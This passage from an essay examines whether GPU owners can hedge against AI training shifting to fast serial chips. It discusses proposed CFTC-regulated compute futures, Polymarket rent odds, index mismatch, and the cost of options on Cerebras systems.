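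The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had not decided on these contracts. In August its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gave the public 60 days to respond. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) explains that the regulator thinks the contracts could help manage risk but worries about opaque prices and market concentration. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time for an October start.

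Citing national security, the Trump administration had already ordered the exchange Kalshi to remove a similar product that let people trade on the price of computing power, according to *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 15 September 2026).

People could still bet on GPU rents at Polymarket, a prediction market. According to Macro Markets, which shows Polymarket's odds, traders saw a 99% chance that the average H200 rent in December 2026 would be above $5 an hour, and a 67% chance that it would be above $6. But a bet on one month's average would not protect a GPU owner against a shift toward serial computation several years away.

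Those odds also show how much the choice of index matters. In October one marketplace listed the H200 at $3.62 an hour. Either rents rose by about two thirds in two months, or the two prices measure different things. An owner who sold futures on one index but earned rent that followed the other could lose on both. This risk is real because the exchanges planned to use different benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). An index of hourly rents would also not capture the fall in the value of the fast network that links a training cluster.

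Futures on GPU rents would be harder to price than futures on gold. A trader can buy gold today and store it for a year, so the futures price stays close to today's price plus interest and storage costs. 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that GPU time cannot be priced this way, because an unused hour cannot be stored. The futures price would depend on the rents traders expected and how much they wanted for taking the risk.

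A new market would probably also be too small for the largest owners. An owner that spent $50 billion on GPUs at $30,000 each would have about 1.7 million of them. Selling next year's hours on all of them at $2.19 an hour would take about $26 billion of futures. Silicon Data publishes forward prices for up to three years ahead. Even contracts that long would expire before many of the dates on which training might become serial.

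### The case against hedging

Fast chips bought today may be obsolete by the time anyone needs them. A company that followed Gwern's advice in 2024 would probably have bought the CS-3. Cerebras has since started shipping the CS-4, and its plans with NVIDIA for 2027 include a CS-5. If each generation halved the time per step, a CS-3 would need two years for a run that a CS-5 could finish in six months. Gwern expects older serial chips to be only slightly slower than new ones, which may be too optimistic if the shift is several years away. A buyer could avoid this problem with an option on whichever system is current when the option is exercised, but it is difficult to agree on a price for a machine that does not exist yet.

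GPU makers may also adopt the technology first. Gwern ruled out NVIDIA and Groq, but NVIDIA now sells a low-latency machine that uses Groq's designs. It could develop a version for training if customers wanted one, and GPU buyers could then order fast chips from their usual supplier. Amazon announced its own chip for running models, the Trainium3SR, on the same day as the agreement between NVIDIA and Cerebras. With more suppliers, a buyer has less need for an option from any one of them. But that would not protect the value of GPUs that companies already own, and the first buyers of a new machine could still gain a lead of a year or more.

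The options will probably cost more than Gwern hoped. Gwern expected Cerebras to sell them for less than they were worth because it was not thinking about serial training. Cerebras may still not be thinking about it, but it now has other customers for its future machines. It would have to turn some of them away to reserve capacity for a buyer who may never use it, and it would charge for that.

A company that wants fast answers anyway can hedge for less by buying low-latency machines and using them to serve customers or generate rollouts while it waits to see whether training changes. The hedge then costs only what the supplier charges for the right to train on the machines, plus the time engineers spend learning how.
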